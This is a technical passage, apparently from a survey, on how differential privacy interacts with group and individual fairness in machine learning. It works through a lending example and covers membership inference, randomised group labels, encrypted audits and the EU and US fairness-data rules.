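The lending example shows how privacy noise can widen the accuracy gap while closing the parity gap. The lender's most accurate rule is correct for 70% of group A and 64% of group B, an accuracy gap of 6 points, and it has a parity gap of 30 points. If privacy noise degrades the model until it approves everyone, its accuracy falls to 60% in group A and 48% in group B, so the accuracy gap doubles to 12 points while the parity gap falls to zero. Privacy would therefore appear to make the lender less fair in a study that measured only accuracy,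 but fairer in one that measured only approval rates.

#### Pretraining and group-aware training

Some private models are pretrained on public data, so they have less to learn from private records. Pretraining doesn't always protect smaller groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face model was pretrained, and its accuracy still fell more for darker-skinned people.

Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, compared ordinary training with a method that minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. They used pretrained models for four of their five datasets. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour, the two methods responded to privacy very differently:

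| Training method | Privacy | Overall accuracy | Gap between best and worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.4% | 55.6 points |
| Ordinary | ε = 0.99 | 93.2% | 77.0 points |
| Worst group first | None | 95.3% | 51.4 points |
| Worst group first | ε = 0.99 | 87.3% | 5.6 points |

Privacy widened the gap between groups under ordinary training but nearly closed it when training focused on the worst-off group. Hansen and colleagues think this is because the noise added for privacy discourages the model from memorising its training data. Earlier research had found that methods focused on the worst-off group need some limit on memorisation to work well on new people.

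The combination reduced disparities on four of the five datasets. The exception was predicting stock volatility from recordings of company calls, which was also the only task without a pretrained model. One exception is too little evidence to tell whether pretraining made the difference. The combination could also sharply lower overall performance. On US product reviews, the model's overall score fell from 0.90 without privacy to 0.34 at ε = 1.01.

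#### Fairer because less useful

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) found that private training often improved measures of group fairness because accuracy fell across groups. The study divided people by protected attribute and true outcome, then compared ordinary and private random forests, which combine many decision trees.

In one test on a bank's marketing data, private training reduced accuracy among customers with the favourable outcome by 55 points for younger customers and 43 points for older ones, leaving both below 5%. Accuracy among these customers is the same as the true positive rate, so the gap between the two age groups' true positive rates must have fallen from more than 7 points to less than 5. This brought the model closer to equal opportunity, but it did so by missing nearly everyone with the favourable outcome. Accuracy rose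 for customers with the unfavourable outcome in both age groups, which suggests that the model was close to a constant classifier.

### Whether fairness exposes people in the training data

Fairness requirements may also affect privacy. Researchers often study this with membership inference, an attack in which someone tries to guess whether a person's record was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so an attacker can submit a record and guess from the model's confidence. This doesn't work on a constant classifier, because it gives the same output for every record.

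A fairness constraint could make this attack easier. To become as accurate on a small group as on a large one, a model may have to fit the small group's few training records very closely. Chang and Shokri attacked models before and after adding fairness constraints, and found that the constraints made the attacks more accurate and could widen the difference in risk between groups.

In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question how widely that result applies. Chang and Shokri used mainly decision trees, only one type of attack, and a single synthetic dataset for their neural network tests. Tian and colleagues trained more than 400 neural networks on three collections of face images, using five fairness methods and up to six attacks. Existing attacks were usually less effective on the fair models because fairness training had made those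 models less confident about most of their training records.

Tian and colleagues found that existing attacks were poorly suited to models with only two possible answers, so failed attacks did not prove that the models were private. They then designed an attack that compares a fair model's predictions with those of the original unfair model. Fairness training had changed predictions differently for people in the training data than for other people, and the new attack used this difference to identify who was in the training data more accurately. A lender that replaced its old model with a fairer one could create the same risk if an attacker had saved the old model's predictions.

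Suleymanov and colleagues tested five fairness methods on several kinds of model and found no general rule. One method reduced the risk of membership inference for random forests but performed poorly on decision trees and neural networks. Overall accuracy changed by only 1 to 3 points, but accuracy within subgroups changed by up to 33. Across all cases, the smallest subgroups tended to be the most exposed.

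A simplified calculation in the same paper explains why. If a model learns about each group mainly from that group's own records, the effect of removing one person is inversely proportional to the group's size. In the lender's file, removing one person would then affect the model's treatment of their group four times as much in group B as in group A.

### Unequal protection from private training

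Differential privacy sets the same upper limit on everyone's risk, but people's actual risks can differ below that limit. With pure differential privacy at ε = 1, an attacker who starts with even odds can correctly guess whether someone was in the training data at most 73% of the time. At ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%, so some groups can be much safer than others.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, argue that earlier tests understated these differences. Those tests used one confidence threshold for all records, or one for each group, to decide who was in the training data. Yang and colleagues trained models many times with random sets of records left out and chose a separate threshold for each record. They then compared the attacker's advantage over guessing, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the most and least exposed digits in MNIST:

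| Test | Gap with ordinary training | Gap with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all records | 2.45 points | 2.63 points |
| One threshold for each group | 1.25 points | 1.25 points |
| One threshold for each record | 4.92 points | 3.54 points |

The older tests suggest that private training didn't reduce the inequality, but the stricter test shows that it did, by more than a quarter.

Groups with longer gradients faced greater privacy risk, and Yang and colleagues reduced the disparity by setting a different clipping limit for each group. Clipping long gradients more heavily would protect the people whose data produced them, but this could conflict with equal accuracy because those people may already be losing the most accuracy.

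Stricter privacy settings don't always protect the smallest subgroup from an attacker. Suleymanov and colleagues tested private models on COMPAS with five fairness methods. For the smallest subgroup, only one method kept the attacker close to random guessing at ε = 3, and none did at ε = 5. That subgroup also lost up to 49 points of accuracy.

A different inequality can arise when people choose their own level of privacy. *INO-SGD* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) considers training methods that give stronger protection to people who ask for it, by using their records less often or clipping their gradients more heavily. If people with a stigmatised disease ask for more privacy, the model learns less about that disease and may work less well for future patients who have it, even if the training data contain equal numbers of people with and without it. The paper's remedy gives less weight to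 the less informative gradients in each batch, while keeping everyone's chosen level of privacy.

### The lack of evidence on individual fairness

Experiments on private training rarely measure individual fairness. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, Hansen and colleagues, Demelius and colleagues, and Suleymanov and colleagues all compare groups without testing whether similar people receive similar scores. The closest evidence comes from Kulynych and colleagues, who measured how often new privacy noise would change the decision about a person. They compared decisions about one person across many models, whereas individual fairness compares two people under the same model.

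Theory also leaves open whether private training makes a model treat similar people more or less alike. In logistic regression, the difference between two people's scores is at most a quarter of the length of the model's weight vector, multiplied by the distance between the people's inputs. Adding independent noise to finished weights usually makes the vector longer, which raises this limit. With 50 weights, an original length of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each weight, the typical length rises to 1.22, so the limit rises by 22%. But clipping during DP-SGD can keep the weights small, which lowers the limit. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by comparing the scores of similar people with and without private training.

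## When group membership itself must stay private

Most of the methods described so far assume that someone knows which group each person belongs to. A lender can't calculate a parity gap without that information, but applicants may not want to reveal their race or religion, and the law may forbid the lender to ask. The lender can still treat groups unequally without knowing who belongs to them, because other details, such as a postcode, can act as a proxy for group membership.

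Individual fairness can also require knowing group membership. A lender that believes the records understate group B's creditworthiness may want to treat the group's low scorers as if they had scored 0.55. It can't do so without knowing who is in group B.

*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) gives the example of the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and Goldman Sachs. Married couples with shared finances complained that the card gave husbands and wives very different credit limits. To check for bias without asking customers their gender, the companies would have had to guess it from other details, and such guesses can understate discrimination.

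### What the law allows

In the United States, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a rule from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that applies the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars most lenders from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. However, many mortgage lenders and some small-business lenders must collect such data so that regulators can monitor them. A lender may also ask in order to test its own compliance, but it must tell applicants that they don't have to answer and that it is not allowed to use the answers to discriminate.

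US lenders also have less reason than before to measure group gaps. In April 2026 the CFPB decided to stop enforcing the Act using statistical evidence that a neutral practice harms one group more than another (disparate impact), according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The change took effect on 21 July, according to NCLC, a consumer law centre.

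The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The exception originally covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

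Under Article 4a, the use of special-category data must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
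- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The article creates no new duty to look for bias. Another part of the Act already imposes one on providers of high-risk systems, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the main high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The deletion condition suits a lender that wants to audit or retrain a model, but it is less suited to a model that requires the group of every new applicant.

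### Computing on encrypted group labels

One way to keep group membership private is to check a model's fairness without letting anyone read the group labels. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) does this by having each person split their label into two random-looking numbers, one for the lender and one for a regulator.

For example, suppose arithmetic starts again at 100, so that 101 counts as 1. An applicant in group B, whose label is 1, picks a random number, say 37, and sends it to the regulator, then sends 64 to the lender. The two numbers add up to 101, which counts as 1, but neither reveals the label on its own. To count the approved applicants who belong to group B, the lender and the regulator each add up their numbers for everyone approved, then combine the two totals. The real system uses much larger numbers and needs further cryptography for steps that involve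 more than addition.

Kilbertus and colleagues use this approach for three tasks:

1. **Certification.** The regulator checks that a model meets a fairness requirement, without seeing the model or anyone's group.
2. **Training.** The lender and the regulator jointly train a model that meets the requirement.
3. **Verification.** An applicant who suspects that the lender has switched models can ask the regulator to check the decision. The regulator holds a digital fingerprint of the certified model and can tell whether the lender is still using it.

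On a laptop, certification took less than a second for each of five datasets. Training took between one minute, for 512 records of German borrowers, and 111 minutes, for 65,536 records of police stops. Accuracy stayed within four percentage points of an unencrypted method. The hardest case was COMPAS, where the model had to be fair on seven protected attributes, one of which had only ten positive cases in the training data. There the model tended to give everyone a negative prediction.

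The method assumes that the lender and the regulator follow the procedure and don't pool their numbers. The lender also sees everyone's other details, so it may still be able to guess their groups. Kilbertus and colleagues could encrypt those details too, with about twice the computation.

Jagielski and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which led them to develop their differentially private algorithms. Encryption protects the labels during the calculation but doesn't limit what the finished model reveals. For example, a lender that knew the group of every past borrower except one, and could reproduce the random choices made in training, could train the model with each possible group for that borrower and see which version matched the finished model.

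### Randomising the label before collection

Randomised response avoids the need for a trustworthy partner and also limits what the finished model can reveal about anyone's group. At ε = 1, each person reports their true group with a probability of 73.1% and the other group with a probability of 26.9%. If every applicant in the lending example does this, the lender's file will look like this on average:

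| | Applicants | Expected repayers | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly in group A | 800 | 480 | 60.0% |
| Truly in group B | 200 | 96 | 48.0% |
| Recorded in group A | 639 | 377 | 59.0% |
| Recorded in group B | 361 | 199 | 55.1% |

The gap in repayment rates falls from 12 points to 3.8, although no applicant's chance of repaying has changed. It shrinks because each recorded group contains members of both groups. Group A is so much larger that about 60% of the people recorded in group B really belong to group A.

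The same mixing hides unfair decisions. The lender's most accurate rule approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B. In the file, the rates appear to be 47.5% and 37.9%, so the 30-point gap looks like 9.6 points. Group B's approval rate is actually 40% of group A's, but it appears to be 79.8%, just below the threshold for passing the US 80% rule.

In this example, the recorded parity gap for any rule that ignores the recorded label is 0.32 times the true gap. This factor is the share of people recorded in group A who truly belong there (91.6%) minus the share of people recorded in group B who truly belong to group A (59.5%). A regulator that allowed a recorded gap of 5 points would therefore allow a true gap of nearly 16 points.

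If the recorded gap is exactly zero, though, the true gap must also be zero. Mozannar and colleagues prove this for any number of groups and for several fairness measures, including statistical parity and equalized odds. Their proof requires that the model ignore the recorded group label when making decisions.

A lender that breaks this condition can equalise recorded approval rates while leaving a large gap in the true ones. Suppose it approves every high scorer, plus 15.5% of the low scorers recorded in group B, which is just enough to bring the recorded gap to zero. The true approval rates are then 52% in group A and 29% in group B, a gap of 23 points. Many of the extra loans have gone to members of group A whose labels happened to change.

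### Correcting for the noise

Because the lender knows how often people report the wrong group, it can work backwards from the recorded figures. The expected number of repayers recorded in group B is

0.731 × (true number) + 0.269 × (576 − true number) = 199.3,

since 576 of the 1,000 applicants are expected to repay. Rearranging gives

true number = (199.3 − 0.269 × 576) / (0.731 − 0.269) = 96.

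The same calculation for all applicants gives 200 people in group B, which restores the repayment rate of 48%. With more than two groups, the lender solves a set of such equations.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. Because the labels are random, the count in a real file differs from the average, and dividing by 0.462 more than doubles any error in it. Randomised response gives the number of repayers recorded in group B a standard deviation of about 11, and the correction raises it to 23. For the gap in repayment rates, the standard deviation rises from about 3 points to roughly 10. The lender can therefore choose between an estimate that is reliably too small and one that is about right on average but could easily be 2 points or 22.

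With 100,000 applicants in the same proportions, the standard deviation of the corrected gap falls to about 1 point. At ε = 0.1, however, the lender would need about 100 times as many applicants as at ε = 1 to get the same precision.

The lender and the regulator could also combine encryption with differential privacy by adding noise to the total inside the encrypted calculation. Nobody would see a true label, and the result would still be differentially private. At ε = 1, the count of group B's repayers would then have a standard deviation of about 3 instead of 23. But applicants would again have to trust the two parties not to collude.

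Mozannar and colleagues prove a limit on the error of a corrected estimate of the equalized odds gap. The limit grows with the square of

C = (k − 2 + e^ε) / (e^ε − 1),

where k is the number of groups. With two groups, C is 1.6 at ε = 1 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1. The limit also depends heavily on the smallest combination of group and outcome, which for the lender is the 96 repayers in group B. It is extremely cautious. To guarantee an error below 5 points with 95% confidence at ε = 1, the lender would need more than a billion records.

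#### Training a fair model from noisy labels

Mozannar and colleagues also use the correction to train models that satisfy approximate equalized odds. They split the records into two halves. On the first half, they train a model that ignores the recorded group label and is roughly fair to the recorded groups. On the second half, they estimate the model's true error rates for each group and use the recorded group label to adjust its decisions. The first step alone would give a weaker fairness guarantee, because a complex model can be fair on its training data but unfair to new people.

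A lender seeking statistical parity can make the second kind of adjustment by approving every high scorer and 67% of the low scorers recorded in group B, rather than the 15.5% that equalised the recorded rates. Both true groups are then approved at a rate of 59%. Accuracy is 65.8%, compared with 67.6% for parity with true labels, because many of the extra approvals go to members of group A and do nothing to close the gap.

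This rule looks very unfair in the lender's own file, where 79% of the people recorded in group B get loans and only 47% of those recorded in group A do. An auditor who didn't correct for the noise would conclude that the lender was discriminating against group A.

### Whether noisy labels make the trained model fairer

Some researchers have found that training on randomised group labels, with no correction, can make a model fairer. These claims need careful reading because randomising the labels shrinks the measured gap between groups, whatever the model does. *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* avoids this problem by testing models using people's true groups.

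The study assumes that a model learns the majority outcome for each combination of features and group. Noise can change which outcome the model learns. Suppose the lender trains its model on loan officers' past decisions instead of repayments, and the officers approved 60% of group A's 400 low scorers and 40% of group B's 160. Approvals outnumber refusals by 80 in group A, and refusals outnumber approvals by 32 in group B. A model trained on the true group labels would therefore approve every low scorer in group A and refuse every one in group B.

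If each label is true with probability p, the expected balance among low scorers recorded in group B is

−32p + 80(1 − p).

At ε = 1 the balance is −1.9, so the model still narrowly refuses group B's low scorers. Below about ε = 0.92 the balance becomes positive and the model approves the low scorers in both groups. The study proves that, for people with the same features, randomising the labels either leaves the difference between groups unchanged or removes it.

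The noise can also remove the difference by making one group worse off. If the officers had approved only 52% of group A's low scorers, approvals would outnumber refusals by 16. With enough noise, group B's refusals would outweigh that margin, and the model would refuse low scorers in both groups.

Both patterns appeared in the study's experiments. On Adult, the share of women with a favourable prediction rose from 91% to 93%, while the share of men did not change. On COMPAS, the parity gap between black defendants and others fell from 21 points to 15, but only because the other defendants received fewer favourable predictions. On a dataset of law graduates taking the bar exam, the gap fell from 13 points to 9.

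#### When the overall gap shrinks

Groups can have different approval rates overall even when people with the same features are treated equally. The study proves that the overall parity gap shrinks towards zero, without reversing, if features are unrelated to group membership and any disadvantage always falls on the same group. The German dataset of borrowers breaks the second condition because women had better outcomes than men among applicants with a poor credit history but worse outcomes among those with a good one. The effect of randomising labels was unstable on this dataset.

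The first condition rarely holds in practice. Without it, randomising the labels still moves the gap in favour of the disadvantaged group but can move it too far. In one artificial dataset, a gap of 39 points against one group became a gap of 46 points against the other. The original model approved people in a middle category only if they belonged to the favoured group. With randomised labels, the model approved everyone in that category. Because the category held 88% of the disadvantaged group but only 40% of the other, the disadvantaged group ended up with a far higher approval rate overall.

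The study's theorem about equal opportunity is less informative than it appears. It shows that noise can't widen the gap if the outcome doesn't depend on group among people with the same features. But under that condition, a model that learns the majority outcome already treats the two groups alike at every combination of features, so randomising the labels changes none of its decisions and the gap stays the same.

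The lending example meets this condition because repayment depends only on the score, so the lender's most accurate model is the same whether the group labels are true, noisy or missing. The model's true parity gap stays at 30 points, while the gap measured from the file falls to 9.6.

According to the study, when ε = 0 the labels are pure noise, and training on them is equivalent to deleting the protected attribute. This is why noise can stop a model from using group membership against people but can't remove a gap that comes from their other features.

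One response is to randomise several sensitive attributes, such as race, sex and age, instead of just one. This makes it harder to infer a hidden attribute from related ones. *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2023) found that it also generally reduced disparities more than randomising one attribute. The paper compared two methods. One randomises each attribute separately and divides ε among them, while the other treats each combination of attributes as a single label. With two groups and three age bands, the second method has six possible labels, and at ε = 1 each person reports the true one only 35% of the time. The choice of method affected fairness only when privacy was weak.

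### A mechanism that minimises the recorded gap

Ordinary randomised response treats both groups the same way. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, looked for the mechanism that makes the gap in recorded outcomes as small as possible at a given level of privacy. With two groups, the solution is simple. Members of the larger group report a label chosen by a fair coin toss, and members of the smaller group report their true label with probability

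1 − e^(−ε)/2.

At ε = 1 this probability is 81.6%. The gap in repayment rates in the lender's file would be only 2.5 points, compared with 3.8 under ordinary randomised response. But the labels are also less informative, because only 56% of applicants have the right one. With 1,000 applicants, the corrected gap has a standard deviation of roughly 15 points instead of 10. A mechanism that is optimal by this standard is therefore a poor choice for a regulator that wants to measure discrimination.

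Ghoukasian and Asoodeh offer a theorem linking a smaller gap in the data to a fairer model. The theorem compares two models that are equally accurate, match the approval rate in the data, and can't gain accuracy or parity without losing some of the other. It also assumes the groups have the same sizes in both datasets. Their two-group mechanism always makes the smaller group look like the majority, so its output never meets this last assumption when compared with the original data. In the lender's file, 563 of the 1,000 applicants would appear to belong to group B.

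The experiments are better evidence, because Ghoukasian and Asoodeh tested their models on unaltered records. On the bar exam data, when privacy was weak, the mechanism nearly halved both the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap between men and women, with little effect on accuracy. They also compared the mechanism, at ε = 1, with FairProjection, which adjusts a finished model, and FairBalance, which reweights the training data. Neither of these methods has a privacy guarantee.

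| Dataset | Other method | Accuracy, randomised labels | Accuracy, other method | Gap, randomised labels | Gap, other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FairProjection | 86.1% | 86.1% | 11.0 points | 11.5 points |
| COMPAS | FairProjection | 68.1% | 68.1% | 24.3 points | 26.8 points |
| Bank marketing | FairBalance | 90.1% | 84.5% | 3.7 points | 8.6 points |
| School mathematics | FairBalance | 91.6% | 91.7% | 5.1 points | 5.8 points |
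| German | FairBalance | 76.3% | 70.4% | 19.7 points | 19.7 points |

The gap is the parity gap in the first two rows and the equal opportunity gap in the others. The bank result is the clearest improvement, and the differences on Adult and the school data are within or close to the margin of error. Large gaps remained on COMPAS and German. The comparison with FairProjection also covers only one level of accuracy, and a developer can set that method to reach a smaller gap at lower accuracy.

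So the true gap can shrink as well as the recorded one. These experiments don't show how much the mechanism adds beyond deleting the protected attribute, because the main comparisons don't include a model trained without that attribute.

### Two similar people in different groups

Randomising group labels limits how far decisions can violate individual fairness if the lender sees only the recorded label when it makes them. The chances of approval for two applicants who differ only in their group can then differ by at most a factor of e^ε, as with randomised scores.

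The corrected parity rule reaches the maximum ratio. It approves 67% of low scorers recorded in group B and none of those recorded in group A. A low scorer therefore has a 48.7% chance of a loan if they truly belong to group B and a 17.9% chance if they truly belong to group A. This difference of about 31 points still breaks the Lipschitz condition, but it is smaller than the 37.5-point difference when the lender reaches parity using true labels.

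The noise can also give identical applicants different chances of a loan. Two low scorers in group B have the same chance before they randomise their labels. If one is then recorded in group A and the other in group B, the first has a 0% chance and the second has a 67% chance. If the lender reuses those labels for later applications, the same random draw will keep affecting each person.

A lender that uses an adjusted metric faces a similar problem. When group labels are randomised at ε = 1, only 52% of the low scorers recorded in group B belong there. The best estimate falls from 0.55 to 0.48 for low scorers recorded in group B and rises from 0.4 to 0.42 for those recorded in group A. The adjustment therefore gives too little credit to most of the people it should help and some credit to people it should not affect.

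## Imposing all three requirements on one model

Researchers have combined individual fairness with group fairness, and each with privacy, but hardly anyone has tried to impose all three on one model. No published method appears to guarantee differential privacy, the Lipschitz condition and a small gap between groups together. Tian and colleagues' INO-SGD paper lists seven works on group fairness under differential privacy and discusses individual fairness separately. According to *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning*, few researchers have studied privacy and fairness together even in theory.

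Sengupta and Mishra (2021), in *Fairly Private Through Group Tagging and Relation Impact*, discuss individual and group fairness but try to enforce only group fairness. Their privacy claim also fails. They shuffle records in t batches of n, using S shufflers, and give ε as ln[t / (n − 1)^S]. For ten batches of 100 records and two shufflers, this formula gives −6.9, but ε can't be negative.

### Which kind of fairness the 2026 papers use

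Several papers from 2026 describe a three-way trade-off, but they usually weigh privacy and one kind of fairness against accuracy. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, for example, measures only group fairness. It reproduces an experiment by Pannekoek and Spigler on the Adult dataset. A neural network trained with ε = 0.1 and a parity penalty was 83.0% accurate and had a parity gap of 4.8 points, while an ordinary network was 84.1% accurate and had a gap of 13.1 points. Privacy and approximate parity worked well together in this experiment.

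Xue and Yu also limit only the parity gap. Their formula moves the smaller group's cut-off further than the larger group's. In the lending example, full parity would require a cut-off of 0.525 for group A and 0.4 for group B, with some applicants at exactly 0.4 refused at random. An applicant who scored 0.5 would then get a loan in group B but not in group A, which is the largest possible violation of the Lipschitz condition.

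Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, train one network to transform people's data and another to guess their protected attribute from the result. They count the data as private if the guesses fail. This offers no protection against a better guesser, so it isn't differential privacy. They describe their aim as giving similar scores to applicants with similar finances, but they penalise the parity gap.

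*Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* considers individuals, but defines unfairness as the largest loss that privacy causes anyone. Besides its impossibility result, the paper gives a purely private method that nearly minimises both the total loss and the largest individual loss when the population is concentrated around the middle. If 1,000 people live along a 10-kilometre road and ε = 1, the largest loss is about 10 metres, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This is encouraging for sharing the loss from privacy, but it guarantees neither the Lipschitz condition nor parity.

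Earlier work that includes individual fairness usually leaves out one of the other requirements. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Fairness Divide*, combine group fairness with individual fairness within each group, but don't require privacy. Their method predicts missing group labels, which works against keeping those labels secret. *Unraveling Privacy Risks of Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* adjusts the training penalties and the links in a network to balance individual fairness against the risk of exposing those links, but it doesn't require parity.

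*Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of fairness under k-anonymity and two related methods, which are older forms of privacy protection. K-anonymity blurs or deletes details until each record matches at least k − 1 others. Individual fairness tended to improve with stronger anonymisation, largely because people's records became more alike. Group measures could worsen by up to four orders of magnitude, but a 10,000-fold increase must have started from a gap of no more than 0.01 points, because no gap can exceed 100 points.

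### Hiding the group label when the model decides

The closest thing to a joint theorem comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*. They randomise a person's protected attribute before the model sees it, then prove that the privacy parameter limits two measures of unfairness. The individual measure compares people who have identical other features but belong to different groups. The group measure compares the groups' averages. Each is the logarithm of the largest ratio between expected outcomes. With pure privacy, and an outcome whose value doesn't itself depend on group, the theorem reduces to

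group measure ≤ individual measure ≤ ε.

At ε = 0.5, for example, two people who differ only in their group would have chances within a factor of 1.65 of each other.

This covers only part of individual fairness, because it places no limit on how differently the model treats people with similar but not identical features. A lender could still approve everyone who scores 0.601 and refuse everyone who scores 0.599.

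The group half of the theorem also assumes that people's other features are unrelated to their group, which isn't true in the lending example. The lender's most accurate rule ignores group membership, so its individual measure is zero, but it approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The group measure is therefore ln(2.5), or about 0.92.

Liu and colleagues suggest transforming the features to remove their connection with the group. The lender could do this by changing 37.5% of group B's low scores to 0.8, so that half of each group had the higher score. The most accurate rule would then give exact parity. But someone would need to know each applicant's true group to make the change. Low scorers in group B would also have a 37.5% chance of a loan, while low scorers in group A would have none. The transformation therefore restores the group guarantee but violates the individual one, at least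 when the metric uses the original scores.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that had to deliver a document to one of two staff members. Their offices were equally far away, but the language models GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently chose Mary, a 55-year-old American, over Tom, a 25-year-old Asian. Randomising the names, ages and races made the choices more even. The experiment can't show how much the method reduces usefulness, because neither choice was better.

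The privacy levels in that experiment are also wrong. Liu and colleagues set ε to p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of reporting a true attribute, but ε should be the logarithm of that ratio. At p = 0.7 they would report 2.33, while the correct values are 0.85 for one attribute and 2.54 for all three together. The trend still holds, because both formulas increase with p.

### What the known theorems imply together

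Published results imply a joint guarantee, although a weaker one than exact parity. No one appears to have published this guarantee as a theorem, so the argument below is a derivation from those results.

1. Train a rule with a differentially private procedure. The rule gives each applicant a chance of approval and ignores group membership.
2. Apply a fixed adjustment that turns any such rule into one that meets the Lipschitz condition. The adjustment doesn't consult the records again, so by post-processing the result is just as private.
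3. Apply the earthmover theorem, which limits the parity gap of any Lipschitz rule to the earthmover distance between the groups.

Privacy therefore holds, and every model that training can produce satisfies

parity gap ≤ earthmover distance.

Privacy noise can change which Lipschitz rule the lender gets, but it can't produce a rule that breaks this limit.

The Lipschitz condition combines easily with privacy because its limits come from the metric. A lender that chose the metric without using private records can enforce those limits exactly. If it learned the metric from those records, as Yeom and Fredrikson did in their experiments, it would need to add noise to the learning process. Parity is harder to combine with privacy because it depends on how many people in each group have each score, which the lender must estimate with noise.

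One way to make the adjustment is to shrink differences. Let K be the largest ratio between the difference in two people's approval chances and the distance between them. If K is above 1, the lender can replace each chance h with

1 + (h − 1) / K.

This divides every difference by K, so no difference can exceed the corresponding distance. The lender's most accurate rule has K = 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, so the formula raises the low scorers' chance from 0% to 60%, which gives the best Lipschitz rule from earlier.

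The lender must calculate K from the finished model. For logistic regression, it can use the upper limit on K, which is a quarter of the weight vector's length. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues instead measure K as the largest ratio among people in a dataset. If those people's records are private, the lender would have to add noise to K, and the result might not cover future applicants. If K is hard to calculate, the lender can use Yeom and Fredrikson's method of adding noise to each applicant's features.

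Some other adjustments don't provide the same guarantee. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (2021) links similar people in a network and penalises differences between their scores. The penalty reduces these differences overall but doesn't cap each one, so the derivation doesn't apply. The method also makes each applicant's score depend on other applicants' details, which may need protection.

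The derivation also covers equalized odds if the earthmover distance is measured separately among repayers and defaulters. In the lending example, the groups' false positive rates can differ by at most 6.9 percentage points.

### The lending example with private training

Suppose the lender doesn't know which scores predict repayment and has to learn this from 1,000 past loans, with the same proportions as its applicants. It counts repayments and defaults at each score:

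| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 | 352 | 88 |
| Score 0.4 | 224 | 336 |

The lender adds Laplace noise to all four counts, approves applicants at each score where repayments outnumber defaults in the noisy counts, and then applies the Lipschitz adjustment. Each person appears in only one count, so noise with a mean size of 1/ε hides whether that person is in the file.

The most likely mistake is to conclude that low scorers usually repay. For that to happen, the noise has to reverse a difference of 336 − 224 = 112. The chance of this is

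(2 + u) × e^(−u) / 4, where u = 112ε.

For high scorers, the difference is 264 instead of 112. The table gives the chance of each mistake and the average accuracy of the final rule.

| ε | Low scorers misread | High scorers misread | Average accuracy | Largest parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 47% | 43% | 53.3% | 12 points |
| 0.01 | 25% | 8% | 59.5% | 12 points |
| 0.03 | 5% | 0.1% | 61.9% | 12 points |
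| 0.1 | 0.005% | Negligible | 62.1% | 12 points |

At ε = 0.1, the lender nearly always gets the rule it would have chosen without privacy. At ε = 0.01, it approves everyone in about 23% of runs, which lowers accuracy but removes the parity gap in those runs. Below about ε = 0.006, the lender would do better on average by approving everyone without consulting the file.

The parity gap never exceeds 12 points, even when the noise makes the lender treat high scorers as the worse risks. The lender then approves 60% of high scorers and all low scorers, so group B's approval rate is 12 points higher than group A's.

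Hiding a record's contents takes twice as much noise as hiding only whether the person is in the file. With the doubled noise, at ε = 0.01, the chance of misreading the low scorers rises from 25% to 37%, and average accuracy falls to 56.8%, below the 57.6% from approving everyone. At ε = 0.1, the chance of misreading them is still only 0.7%.

The usual rule also passes the US 80% rule, a common legal yardstick, because it approves 80% of group A and 68% of group B, a ratio of 85%. So at ε = 0.1 the lender has a model that satisfies pure differential privacy, is exactly fair to individuals under the original metric, passes the 80% rule and is 4.5 points more accurate than the best constant classifier. The model that randomises applicants' own scores at ε = 1 has the same 12-point gap but narrowly fails the 80% rule, because it approves 56.7% of group A and 44.7% of group B, a ratio of 79%.

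Two features of the example make this result look better than a real lender could expect. The lender in the example has to learn only two facts, whereas a model with dozens of features must learn much more from the same records. The guarantee also covers only people's chances of getting a loan. The lender tosses a separate coin for each low scorer, so the gap in loans it actually grants will typically differ from 12 points by about three points.

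### Closing the remaining gap

A regulator may want parity rather than a limited gap. The lender can come close to parity with fair affirmative action, which approves low scorers at a different rate in each group, 60% in group A and 75% in group B.

The lender has to work out the 75% rate from the number of high scorers in group B. The true number is 40. If noise raises it to 50, and the lender knows that the group has 200 members, the rate that seems to match group A's overall 80% is

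(0.8 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 73.3%.

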